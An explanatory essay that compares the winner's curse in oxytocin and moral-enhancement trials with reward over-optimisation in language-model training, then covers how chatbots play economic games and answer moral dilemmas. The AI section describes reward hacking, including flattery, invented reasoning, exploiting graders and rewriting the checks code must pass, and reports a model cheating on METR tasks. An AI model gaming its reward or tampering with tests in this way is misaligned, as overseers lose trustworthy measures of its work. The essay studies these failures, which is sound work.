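If the drug's effect carried over to daily life in line with the average correlation of 0.14 between games and field behaviour, it would raise everyday generosity by 0.07 × 0.14, or about 0.01 SD. A trial would need more than 150,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect. Both figures depend on a causal link that nobody has shown. The correlation comes from comparing different people, so we can't infer from it what happens when a drug changes one person's score.

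### Oxytocin and the trust game

Oxytocin has gone through this process in public over the past 20 years. In *Oxytocin increases trust in humans* (2005), Kosfeld, Heinrichs and colleagues gave male students in Zurich a nasal spray of oxytocin or a placebo and had them play the trust game 50 minutes later. Investors could send 0, 4, 8 or 12 units of money to each of four trustees, without learning between rounds what the trustees had returned. The 29 investors on oxytocin sent an average of 9.6 units, and the 29 on the placebo sent 8.1.

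The experiment had better controls than many later ones. Another 61 students made the same choices with a random mechanism in place of the trustee, and oxytocin made no difference, so it had not simply made people more willing to gamble. Oxytocin also did not significantly change how much investors expected to get back, which counts against the idea that it made them more optimistic. The main result was less certain, with a p-value of 0.029 in a one-tailed test, or about 0.06 in a two-tailed one.

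Trustees on oxytocin returned no more money than trustees on the placebo. Kosfeld and colleagues concluded that the hormone helps people approach a stranger who might betray them, rather than making them more prosocial in general. They added that selfish people could exploit this effect. Trustworthiness is closer to a virtue than trust is, so even if the result was correct, it was weak support for oxytocin as a moral enhancer.

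It became famous all the same. *Oxytocin—a social peptide?*, a later review, puts it at the head of a cluster of 453 papers, most of them on oxytocin sprays. Journalists called oxytocin the "moral molecule", online shops sold it as a spray that builds trust, and Savulescu was among those who proposed it for couples, according to Nave, Camerer and McCullough (2015), in *Does Oxytocin Increase Trust in Humans?*

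Nave and colleagues found six later experiments that gave people oxytocin and had them play the trust game. Together with the original 2005 experiment, these covered 481 people, and the average effect was 0.08 SD (confidence interval −0.12 to 0.28). The effect in the 2005 experiment alone was 0.51 SD, with a standard error of 0.27. If we assume, as in the worked example, that true effects have an SD of 0.1, the shrinkage formula turns 0.51 into 0.06. This is close to the average of 0.08 partly by luck, since the 0.1 was invented, but anyone could have done the calculation in 2005.

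Nave and colleagues also doubt that the spray reliably reaches the brain. They knew of only one human study that had found more oxytocin in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord, and it had treated three people. The level rose only 75 minutes after the spray, whereas most experimenters start their tasks after about 45.

### Low power and a file drawer

Power is the chance that a trial detects an effect that really exists. Hasse Walum and two colleagues estimated that the average oxytocin spray study in healthy people had a power of 16%, and that more than 80% of the positive findings were false, as Lane, Luminet and colleagues (2016) report in *Is there a Publication Bias in Behavioural Intranasal Oxytocin Research on Humans?*

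Suppose that researchers run 1,000 experiments with 16% power and that 50 of them test a real effect. They will detect 8 of the 50. Of the other 950 experiments, 5%, or about 48, will come out significant by chance, so about 86% of the significant findings will be false. If 200 of the experiments tested a real effect, the share would be about 56%, so the estimate depends heavily on a guess about how many of the effects are real.

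Low power also distorts true findings. In a trial with 32 people per group, a measured effect must be at least 0.49 SD to be significant. A real effect of 0.1 SD can therefore reach significance only if the trial measures it as at least about five times its true size.

Lane and colleagues' laboratory at the Université catholique de Louvain had produced one of the most striking oxytocin results. Volunteers answered questions about their sexual habits and fantasies, put the answers in an envelope and could seal and tape it before handing it over. In the placebo group 80% did both, compared with 7% of the oxytocin group, an effect of about 2 SD. But the experimenter knew who had taken oxytocin. The team repeated the task twice with experimenters who did not know, and the effect disappeared both times. *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust* (Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues, 2015)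 concludes that the results rule out a large effect but not a small one. Mistakes like this are not ordinary sampling noise, and they can give errors heavier tails than a bell curve, which can make the winner's curse much worse than the formula suggests.

The group then published all its oxytocin work from 2009 to 2014, a total of eight studies with 453 people and 25 tasks. Only one task, the original envelope experiment, showed a significant overall effect, and chance alone would produce about one such result in 25 tasks. The average effect on thoughts, feelings and behaviour was 0.003 SD, with a confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.10.

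Until then, outsiders had seen five articles, four of which reported an effect of oxytocin. Journals had repeatedly rejected the group's null results, including a study of compassion that was rejected twice after review. The researchers write that their data turned them from "believers" into "skeptics". One laboratory may not be typical, and this one disclosed its unpublished results because they were embarrassing, but other groups submitted to the same journals.

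### How one drug becomes many candidates

A single drug can supply 20 candidates if researchers try it with enough outcomes, conditions and kinds of people. The follow-ups that Nave and colleagues describe show how easily this happens:

- In a brain-scanning study with 49 people, oxytocin made almost no difference at first. The researchers then told the volunteers that half of their partners had betrayed them. People on the placebo cut their investments, and people on oxytocin did not. A later study with 40 people did not find this.
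- The Louvain group found that oxytocin raised investments only with partners whose descriptions made them seem reliable. But the largest effect was in a game against a computer, and when Nave and colleagues adjusted for that, the effect on trust vanished.
- In a third study, with 104 people, oxytocin did not raise trust in any condition, and women on oxytocin trusted less.

The problem is hard to see because each result suggests a reasonable story about when oxytocin works. It can arise even when a researcher runs only one extra test, for example because she finds no overall effect but notices a difference between men and women. If the sexes had looked alike, she might have noticed and tested a difference between anxious and calm volunteers instead. The analyses she would have run under other results count as candidates too.

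In the worked example, suppose the researchers score five unrelated outcomes for each of the 20 drugs and report the best result. There are now 100 candidates, and the highest of 100 draws lies about 2.51 SD above the mean, so the winner's apparent effect is 0.68 SD instead of 0.50. Its expected true effect rises only from 0.07 to 0.09. The apparent effect increases less if the outcomes are closely related, but most teams want outcomes that capture different things.

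### The large replications

Declerck, Boone and colleagues (2020) tried to settle the matter in *A registered replication study on oxytocin and trust*, which tested 677 men in Magdeburg and Antwerp. The team included Ernst Fehr, the senior researcher on the 2005 experiment. Their paper was a registered report, so before they collected the data, the journal had reviewed their plan and agreed in principle to publish the results.

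In the original experiment, the students sat together for a few minutes before playing, but most of the follow-ups skipped this. The team therefore assigned some men to a group of eight who sat at a table and could talk, and others to private cubicles where they met nobody. They first ran 11 pilot sessions, partly because some friendlier meetings had pushed the average investment to almost 11 of 12 units, which left oxytocin little room to raise it.

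Declerck and colleagues had predicted that oxytocin would raise trust most after the meeting, but it did not. Among men who had met nobody, those on oxytocin sent about 0.5 units more than those on the placebo, which was not a significant difference. Among men who had had the meeting, those on oxytocin sent about 0.1 units less. The blinding had worked, since men on oxytocin were no more likely than the others to think they had taken a hormone. Declerck and colleagues wrote that the general claim that oxytocin increases trust "can no longer be endorsed".

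They also looked for groups in whom it might work. The supplement to their paper splits or adjusts the data by nasal congestion, nose surgery, discomfort from the spray, autistic traits, sociability, attitude to risk and general disposition to trust, among other things. Several of these analyses gave a p-value below 0.05 for something involving oxytocin. One involved discomfort from the spray (p = 0.033). In another, oxytocin raised investments among men with little disposition to trust who had met nobody (p = 0.039). In *Oxytocin and Trust*, their own summary, the researchers say they had not anticipated this last result and that readers should treat it with caution.

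Two teams have since followed it up, with different results. In *Absence of a meaningful effect of intranasal oxytocin on trusting behavior*, Kroll et al. tested another 211 people and pooled their data with data from 321 people in the 2020 study. They found no evidence that oxytocin raised trust, or that its effect depended on how trusting people were to begin with. They also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is small enough to fall inside a range chosen beforehand. Their own data were inconclusive, but the pooled effect fell inside the range.

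That is less reassuring if the range is wide. In the version of the plan sent to reviewers, the range was −0.33 to 0.33 SD. One reviewer called this wide because the median effect across meta-analyses of oxytocin was only 0.14 SD, even before correction for publication bias. The winning drug in the worked example, with a true effect of 0.07, would fall well inside that range.

The other team included Declerck and Fehr. In August 2026, Vogt, Bengart and colleagues reported a preregistered trial in *Oxytocin increases trust in men low in dispositional trust*. The 359 men had scored low on a trust questionnaire and played in complete anonymity. Those on oxytocin sent about 15% more money, or 16.9% more when the researchers added 219 low-trust men from an earlier sample.

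The two findings need not conflict. Volunteers in the trial by Kroll et al. spent time talking in small groups, and in the 2020 data the effect on wary men had also disappeared when they met the others first. The pooled figure of 16.9% implies an effect of roughly 20% in the earlier sample, compared with 15% in the new trial. If the hypothesis came partly from the earlier sample, 15% is the better estimate.

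This is the best evidence so far that oxytocin affects trust, because the researchers stated the hypothesis before testing it on new people. But the team includes the 2005 study's senior researcher, so an independent group should repeat it. The claim is also much narrower than the one that made oxytocin famous. It covers wary men who never meet the people they are dealing with, whereas Kosfeld and colleagues found their effect in ordinary students who had sat together beforehand.

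Trust is also a strange target for moral enhancement. According to the University of Zurich's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust*, Fehr thinks the hormone may make men expect more cooperation or fear being cheated less. Neither effect would make them less likely to cheat others, and whether they should trust strangers more depends on how trustworthy those strangers are.

Studies keep reporting effects under new conditions. *Oxytocin has opposite effects on men's generosity depending on their childhood experiences* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which a dose of oxytocin increased donations among adults who had suffered more adversity as children. The finding may be true, but it is the same kind of result as the low-trust finding was in 2020, and it needs the same scrutiny.

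### What the remedies buy

The first remedy is a larger second trial. A repeat of the same size is nearly useless, because a drug with a true effect of 0.07 SD would reach significance in the right direction only about one time in 20. Researchers can instead test each of the five drugs that scored best in the first round on 400 people per group, which lowers the standard error to 0.07 SD. The table compares this with other ways of choosing among the same 20 drugs.

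| Method | People needed | Winner looks like | Winner's true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 drugs, 32 per group | 1,280 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Same, then the best five with 400 per group | 5,280 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| All 20 drugs, 400 per group | 16,000 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Perfect measurement | – | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The two-stage method uses a third as many people as testing every drug thoroughly and gets most of the benefit. The winner's curse remains, so the final drug still looks better than it is, but a team that expected an effect of 0.18 and got 0.13 would not be badly misled. All these effects are measured in the dictator game, so the chosen drug would still have to be tested outside the laboratory.

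If every trial is the same size, shrinkage lowers the estimated effects without changing their ranking, but it can change which drug ranks first when trials differ in size. Suppose one drug scores 0.50 SD with 32 people per group and another scores 0.20 SD with 400 per group. After shrinkage, the estimates are 0.07 and 0.13, so the second drug is the better bet.

The weakness of shrinkage is that researchers must assume how much true effects vary. If their SD were 0.3 instead of 0.1, the score of 0.50 would shrink only to about 0.30. Twenty small trials cannot reliably estimate this SD, because their scores would vary almost as much if every drug were useless. Researchers would have to estimate it from large trials of similar drugs, and enthusiasts and sceptics will probably choose different trials.

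Neither remedy helps if the drug changes giving in the game for reasons unrelated to concern for others. Suppose that each drug's effect on giving has two independent parts, one from concern and one from something specific to the game, such as carelessness with money, each with an SD of 0.1. The winner of the small trials would then have a true effect on giving of about 0.13 SD, half from each part. A second trial with a million people would estimate that effect very precisely, but half of it would still be unrelated to concern.

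To remove that half, the confirmation trial needs a new outcome measure, such as a staged request for help, that does not share the game's peculiarities. It should also keep the old measure, so that researchers can tell a drug that does nothing from one that only affects the game. Many of the oxytocin follow-ups changed the partners, the feedback and the social setting at once, so when they failed, defenders could say that the original effect depended on whatever had changed.

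Preregistration deals with the hidden candidates. A team that names one outcome, one group of people and one analysis in advance has one candidate, and readers can check that the team kept to it. Preregistration also lets reviewers object to the number of tests before the data come in, which nobody could do in 2005, and their objections can be published. Espinosa (2023), in *Does oxytocin enhance pro-social behaviors?*, published the reviews of Kroll et al.'s plan, including his own objection that they meant to test three hypotheses on the same outcome without correcting for multiple testing.

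A team can only register its own trial. Twenty teams could each register a single outcome for a single drug, follow their plans exactly and publish whatever they found, and the drug with the best result would still appear to have an effect of 0.50 SD when its real effect was 0.07 SD. Whoever compared the 20 papers to choose a drug to develop would have to correct for this.

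## Over-optimised rewards in AI compared with enhancement trials

Choosing the best of 20 drugs is a mild form of optimisation. The companies that build language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, optimise much harder for a score that stands in for human judgement. Researchers have measured how both the score and its target change as optimisation increases, but nobody has done this for a moral proxy.

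### How a reward stands in for human judgement

A language model first learns to continue text from a very large collection of writing. It can then answer a question in many ways, some more useful than others. Developers train it further to make the useful answers more likely, but people cannot grade the huge number of answers that this training produces. The usual solution, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), needs people to judge only a sample of them.

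People compare pairs of answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developer uses their choices to train a second program, the reward model, which gives any answer a single number. In the standard version, the numbers should satisfy

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

so an answer that scores one point more than another should win about 73% of comparisons. The developer then adjusts the language model to maximise

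average reward − λ × KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave at the start. A large λ (lambda) keeps the model close to its starting point, while a small λ lets training optimise the reward almost freely.

Best-of-n selection is simpler because it leaves the language model unchanged. The model produces n answers, and the user sees the one with the highest reward. This is the same procedure as running small trials of n drugs and keeping the one with the best result. The KL divergence of best-of-n selection from the original model is roughly log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 2 for the best of 20 and 10 for the best of 60,000.

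*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the reward as a lossy compression of what people want. The reward combines truthfulness, tone and safety into one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated one can earn the same reward. The moral totals in the three-treatment example had the same weakness.

### The peak and the fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model is optimised too strongly against a reward model. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels. They then optimised language models against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

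The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of KL, these formulas fitted the gold reward:

- Best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

The values of α and β depend on the proxy model. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold reward in best-of-n selection is 0.75 at d = 1, peaks at 1 when d = 2, and returns to zero at d = 4. The peak corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. With reinforcement learning, the peak comes where log d = α/β − 1, and the decline after it is slower. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted their results up to n = 60,000.

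Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to extremal Goodhart, because ordinary noise cannot explain it. If the proxy equals the true reward plus normally distributed noise, the expected true reward follows the same shrinkage formula as the drug with the best score. It is smaller than the proxy suggests, but it never falls as the proxy rises. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, and its scores are a poor guide to them. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping.

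Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A KL penalty acted like stopping training early, because it did not raise the gold reward available at a given distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings. Their experiment also cannot show what happens when human judges prefer answers that only look right, because it used a program in place of human judges.

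### Later measurements

The same pattern appears in methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments of the answers in place of the gold reward and found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted those judgments well.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much the number of comparisons matters. In theory and in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gain grew roughly with

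√(the smaller of log M and KL)

where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about 40%. Data therefore buys improvement slowly, and a developer with few comparisons should stop optimising sooner than one with many.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports results from three early points in the training of a model on legal questions. Over these points, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on separate questions fell from 50% to 33%. That test had only 84 questions, but a comparison on 320 questions before and after the whole training run was much clearer. The trained model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and only four right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers also became longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

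### Three answers and a reward that ranks the worst one first

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, describes a simple example in which a language model can give three answers to a question. Each answer has a true acceptability (the probability that it is a good answer) and a score on an irrelevant feature that the reward model has also learned to reward. The reward is 0.6 × acceptability + 0.4 × irrelevant feature score.

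| | Share before training | Acceptability | Irrelevant feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Answer 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Answer 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Answer 3 is the worst answer but has the highest reward. Before training, the correlation between reward and acceptability is still about 0.88, because the model rarely gives answer 3. By the usual standards this reward would look like an excellent measure, since the average correlation between economic games and behaviour in the field was 0.14.

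Training multiplies each answer's share by e^(reward/λ), then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. Gans gives the starting point and the limit as λ approaches zero, and the rows between them follow from the formula.

| λ | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.59 | 0.82 |
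| 0.03 | 92% | 1% | 7% | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Close to 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Light training helps because it mostly replaces answer 2 with answer 1. Once answer 2 is almost gone, further training can raise the reward only by replacing answer 1 with answer 3. The reward then rises by hundredths of a point while acceptability falls by more than half.

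### What decides whether pushing helps

Optimising an imperfect reward does not always make results worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a reward that is always exactly five points too high does no harm, because it still ranks the answers correctly. Errors matter when they favour particular answers. The paper also cites an analysis of best-of-n selection, which found that results can follow four patterns as n grows: they improve steadily, improve and then decline, decline from the start, or decline and then improve.

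Much depends on how often very large errors occur. Suppose a reward model scores 999 answers in 1,000 exactly right, and the quality of those answers follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and an SD of 1. The remaining answer is nonsense with a quality of −1, but a quirk of its wording earns it a reward of 10.

| Answers to choose from | Chance that they include nonsense | Average reward of the winner | Average quality of the winner |
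|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.5 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 10.0 | −1.0 |

A developer who checked the reward model on 500 ordinary answers would have a 61% chance of finding no mistakes. The reward model's flaw hardly matters when it is used to choose from ten answers, but it ruins the choice when there are 10,000.

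Mathematicians distinguish a weak Goodhart effect, in which further optimisation of the proxy stops helping the target, from a strong one, in which it harms the target. Rare but enormous errors in the proxy can produce either effect, and limiting the KL divergence from the original model may not prevent them. Suppose the original model would give a certain answer once in a billion times, and that answer mistakenly receives a reward of 10,000. Training the model to give it 1% of the time raises the average reward by about 100. The KL divergence is only about 0.15, less than that from picking the better of two answers, and the other 99% of answers are no better than before.

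In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) recommend limiting a different measure of distance, the Rényi divergence, which penalises such jumps much more heavily. In the example, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 11.5. They prove that this limit keeps the reward under control when errors have heavy tails, and in their experiments it also kept the proxy closer to the gold reward than a KL limit did.

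In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that strong Goodhart is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The example with nonsense answers supports the claim about the breaking point, since ordinary tests would probably miss the flaw. The claim about the default is harder to accept because the outcome depends so much on the kind of error. A developer who measures the true outcome can also find the peak during training, as Gao and colleagues did with their gold reward.

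Researchers now study how to detect over-optimisation in practice. *Whether or Where?* (2026) examines whether the answers with the highest proxy scores in a fixed pool are really the best. If they aren't, that is a warning sign of trouble in best-of-n selection. The paper also describes earlier methods that select answers more cautiously when rewards have heavy tails.

### Limiting the optimiser

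In Gans's example, moderate training gives the best result, and this holds more widely. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies AI systems that pursue a fixed objective defined by outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, a sufficiently capable system with almost any such objective leads to catastrophe, unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Random or simple behaviour is safe. An untrained robot just falls over, but a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal unrelated to human values would probably do catastrophic damage.

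They also prove that limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable results. So a flawed objective may still be worth using if it isn't pushed too hard, but the right limit is difficult to find. In the three-answer example, the best λ is about 0.03, but only somebody who already knows the true acceptability of each answer can calculate that.

### Extreme harm aversion

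Enhancement trials have not yet pushed a score far enough to show an extremal effect, but the shock task makes it easy to see what one would look like. Leaving out loss aversion, a person whose harm aversion is κ has a price of κ/(1 − κ) pounds per shock:

| κ | Price per shock |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | £1 |
| 0.9 | £9 |
| 0.99 | £99 |

Citalopram raised the average κ for shocks to a stranger from about 0.31 to 0.42. In that range, most people would welcome a rise in the price someone demands for giving a shock, at least to a stranger. But if a programme counted every rise in κ as progress and kept raising it, a nurse could end up with a κ of 0.99. She would refuse to give an injection that hurt as much as one shock unless it was worth more than £99 to the patient, so some useful vaccinations would not happen. As κ approached 1, that threshold would rise without limit, and she would refuse to give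 a painful injection even to save the patient's life.

This is an extrapolation, since the researchers fitted the formula to choices between small sums of money and mild shocks. Nobody knows how people with such a high κ would behave in a hospital, but a programme that kept raising κ would rely on this extrapolation.

Many games would not detect the problem, because their scores have a maximum. A volunteer who gives away all £5 in a dictator game gets the same score whether or not her generosity has sensible limits.

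### Who games the measure

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, meaning how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, its estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored the tasks on which the model had cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust.

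Wang and colleagues describe four levels at which a model can exploit its reward. It can exaggerate surface features such as length or flattery, reach the right result by a shortcut and invent the reasoning, exploit the weaknesses of the person or system grading it, or tamper with the test, for example by rewriting the checks its code has to pass. Training makes any behaviour that earned a reward more likely, including cheating, so none of this requires malice. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for this kind of manipulation and warned that their formulas might fail for more capable ones.

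In enhancement trials, any gaming of the measures has to come from people, because a drug, unlike an AI system, cannot look for loopholes. A sponsor can test its drug on several dictator games and report only the one with the best result. Volunteers in an anonymous study have little to gain by cheating, but that would change if the scores had consequences. A prisoner whose parole depended on a dictator game could secure his release by giving away £5. Job applicants already rate themselves as fairer than research volunteers do, and if a company hired on moral scores, many more applicants would probably practise the test.

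### How the two cases differ

| | Training a language model | Enhancement trials |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of optimisation | Hundreds or thousands of training steps, or the best of up to 60,000 answers | Usually one dose, or the best of perhaps 20 drugs |
| Access to the true outcome | People can check samples of answers quickly, but may misjudge them | Researchers would have to follow volunteers for months |
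| Chance to correct | Developers can go back to an earlier version or collect new comparisons | A single dose wears off, but a lasting change may not |
| Who games the measure | The model, through whatever training rewards | Sponsors, researchers, and volunteers with something to gain |

Correcting the reward model during training can help a great deal. Gao and colleagues calculate, under simplifying assumptions, that retraining it on new human judgements over k rounds adds βd log k to the final gold reward. With the earlier values of β = 0.25 and d = 2, four rounds would add about 0.7. The new judgements help because they cover the kinds of answers that the model being trained now gives, but they do not remove the ordinary loss from noise. Enhancement researchers could similarly change the games between rounds of testing, but to choose better games they would need to know how the volunteers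 behave outside the laboratory.

AI developers can also rerun an optimisation from the same starting point with a different λ and compare the results. Enhancement researchers cannot return a volunteer to exactly the same starting point before each treatment, and some proposed treatments, such as genetic changes, would be hard or impossible to undo.

### Do trials and AI fail in different ways?

The comparison suggests that enhancement trials would fail mainly through selecting lucky results and using treatments that raise the score by the wrong causal route, while AI training would fail mainly through pushing scores to extremes and gaming them.

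There is good evidence for the trial side of the comparison. Oxytocin's early results shrank in larger studies, as regressional Goodhart predicts, and the citalopram and propranolol results may both be examples of causal Goodhart. A single dose that shifts a score by half a standard deviation is unlikely to push anyone into an extreme range.

The claim about AI needs more qualification, because optimisation often follows the wrong causal route there too. Good legal answers often contain legal jargon, but adding jargon does not make an answer correct. Gao and colleagues say that causal Goodhart would look much like regressional Goodhart in their experiments, so their curves cannot be used to separate the two. In many cases, the extreme results from following the wrong route for long enough. A reward that slightly favours long answers does little harm early in training, but a great deal after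 weeks.

Trials are also vulnerable to the errors that ruin best-of-n selection. The unblinded envelope experiment with oxytocin produced a false effect of about 2 SD. If one trial in 100 has a mistake of that size, and each drug is tested in one trial, a set of 20 drugs has about an 18% chance of including at least one such mistake. For 200 drugs the chance is about 87%, and the mistaken result will often be the one selected.

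So the division seems to reflect how hard people currently optimise the measures, not a difference between drugs and software. If regulators approved moral enhancers on the basis of game scores, or parole boards used those scores, trials would start to fail in the ways that AI training does. There is also less evidence about trials than the contrast implies. Gao and colleagues could see the gold reward fall because they measured it at every step. Trials of citalopram, propranolol and MDMA have measured only the proxy, so a fall in the target would have gone unnoticed.

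Enhancement researchers could draw a similar curve by giving several doses and measuring, at each dose, a game score and whether people respond to a staged request for help. If helping fell above some dose while the score kept rising, that dose would be the peak. Detecting an effect of 0.35 SD takes 130 people per group, so a trial with four doses and a placebo would need 650 volunteers, slightly fewer than Declerck and colleagues tested with oxytocin.

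## Economic games and moral dilemmas given to language models

Researchers have also given the dictator game, the trolley problem and other moral tests to language models. Some want to know how a model will behave when people let it negotiate or make decisions for them. Others have proposed using models in place of volunteers in psychology experiments. The test score is again a proxy in both cases. Models differ from volunteers in ways that make some of the earlier problems worse and others easier.

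### How a game becomes a prompt

A researcher writes the rules of a game as a prompt, the text that a model receives, and treats the model's reply as its move. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) gave 25 models 38 games this way. The prompt for the prisoner's dilemma contains the payoffs, the moves in every earlier round and a request for the next choice. Affonso labels the options J and F, in random order, so that the words "cooperate" and "defect" do not hint at an answer.

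The question can also ask the model for a judgement, a prediction or a decision. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) follows the same story with "Is it right to report?", "Do people report?" or "Do you report?". Some models refuse to answer. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet occasionally replied that an AI has no moral preferences, and the researchers sent a standard follow-up telling them to pick an option. The scores therefore include some answers that the models gave only after this follow-up.

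A model's replies are partly random, so researchers start many fresh sessions and average the results. In *A Turing Test*, Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023) had two versions of ChatGPT play every role in six games 30 times. They point out that this is closer to testing one volunteer 30 times, with no memory of her earlier answers, than to testing 30 volunteers.

Mei and colleagues asked chatbots how they would behave in economic games, without paying them. Unlike a volunteer who gives away £5, a model that answers "£5" gives up nothing, and there may be no partner to receive the money. Describing the consequences in the prompt does not create a stake either, and it often makes little difference to the answer. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash gave the same answer to a dilemma in 84% to 88% of cases whether or not the text described the consequences.

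If people care about what a model will do for them, and not about its willingness to sacrifice, a generous score is not always a good one, because a model acting as an agent usually spends somebody else's money. Mei and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT played as if it gave equal weight to its own payoff and its partner's. That would be admirable in a person dividing her own money, but a serious fault in an agent that a family has asked to negotiate the price of a house.

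### Cooperation from 1.5% to 71.5%

Mei and colleagues compared ChatGPT with 88,595 people, mostly students, who had played the same games on a teaching platform. GPT-4 always offered half as a dictator and as the proposer in the ultimatum game. It cooperated in about 92% of first rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, and GPT-3.5 in 77%, compared with 45% for people. Neither version ever made the most selfish choice in the dictator, trust or public goods games, although many people did. Although they have no reputation to protect, both versions became more generous, as people with one do, when the prompt asked them to explain their choices or said that a third party would observe them.

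Xie et al. (2024) repeated the experiment with five newer models and found cooperation rates between 60% and 100%. Affonso tested a larger set of models in repeated games of the prisoner's dilemma and found rates from 1.5% to 71.5%, which does not support the conclusion that chatbots are generally nicer than people. The table shows three models' cooperation rates over all the games and in the tenth and final round.

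| Model | Overall | Final round |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | Below 3% |

In the final round, a defector no longer has to fear retaliation. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine, but never in the final round. Its overall score does not show this change, and a researcher who ran only nine rounds would not have found it. Affonso suggests that cooperation may be something like an end in itself for the Claude models, but concedes that they may just not apply the reasoning that favors defection. People cooperate in about 37% of one-shot games, but this is a poor benchmark for repeated games, in which cooperating early can be profitable.

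Scores also changed greatly between versions. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini and 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. Affonso writes that a company moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often, but this is wrong, since defection less than doubles, from about 50% to 94%. The underlying warning is still sound, because one version's test result is a poor guide to the next version's.

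### Dilemmas and the word "no"

The Moral Machine was an online experiment that asked the public whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023) gave such scenarios to chatbots, and *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) did so in several languages. The 2024 paper found that the models' preferences differed from people's, sometimes strongly, and changed with the language of the prompt.

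It is unclear how reliable these results are. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined earlier work on models' moral judgements and found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change the models' answers. They concluded that the earlier findings "cannot be upheld".

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with people in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* and found two biases in the models. The first was omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing. People have it too, but according to Affonso's summary the gap was 45 percentage points in models and 5 in people. The second was a bias towards answering "no", which people did not show. Because of it, rewording the question could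 reverse the models' advice. The biases appeared in several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and probably came from the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

The bias towards "no" can make a moral score meaningless. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, shows how to separate the opinion from the answer format. Suppose that p₁ is the probability that a model favours sacrificing one person when the question is "Do you approve?", and p₂ is the probability that it favours the sacrifice when the question is "Do you oppose?". Then

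opinion = p₁ + p₂ − 1

pull of the format = p₁ − p₂

A model that says "no" to both questions 90% of the time has a p₁ of 0.1 and a p₂ of 0.9. Its opinion score is 0 and the pull of the format is −0.8. Asking only the first question would suggest that the model almost always rejects the sacrifice, while asking only the second would suggest that it almost always accepts it.

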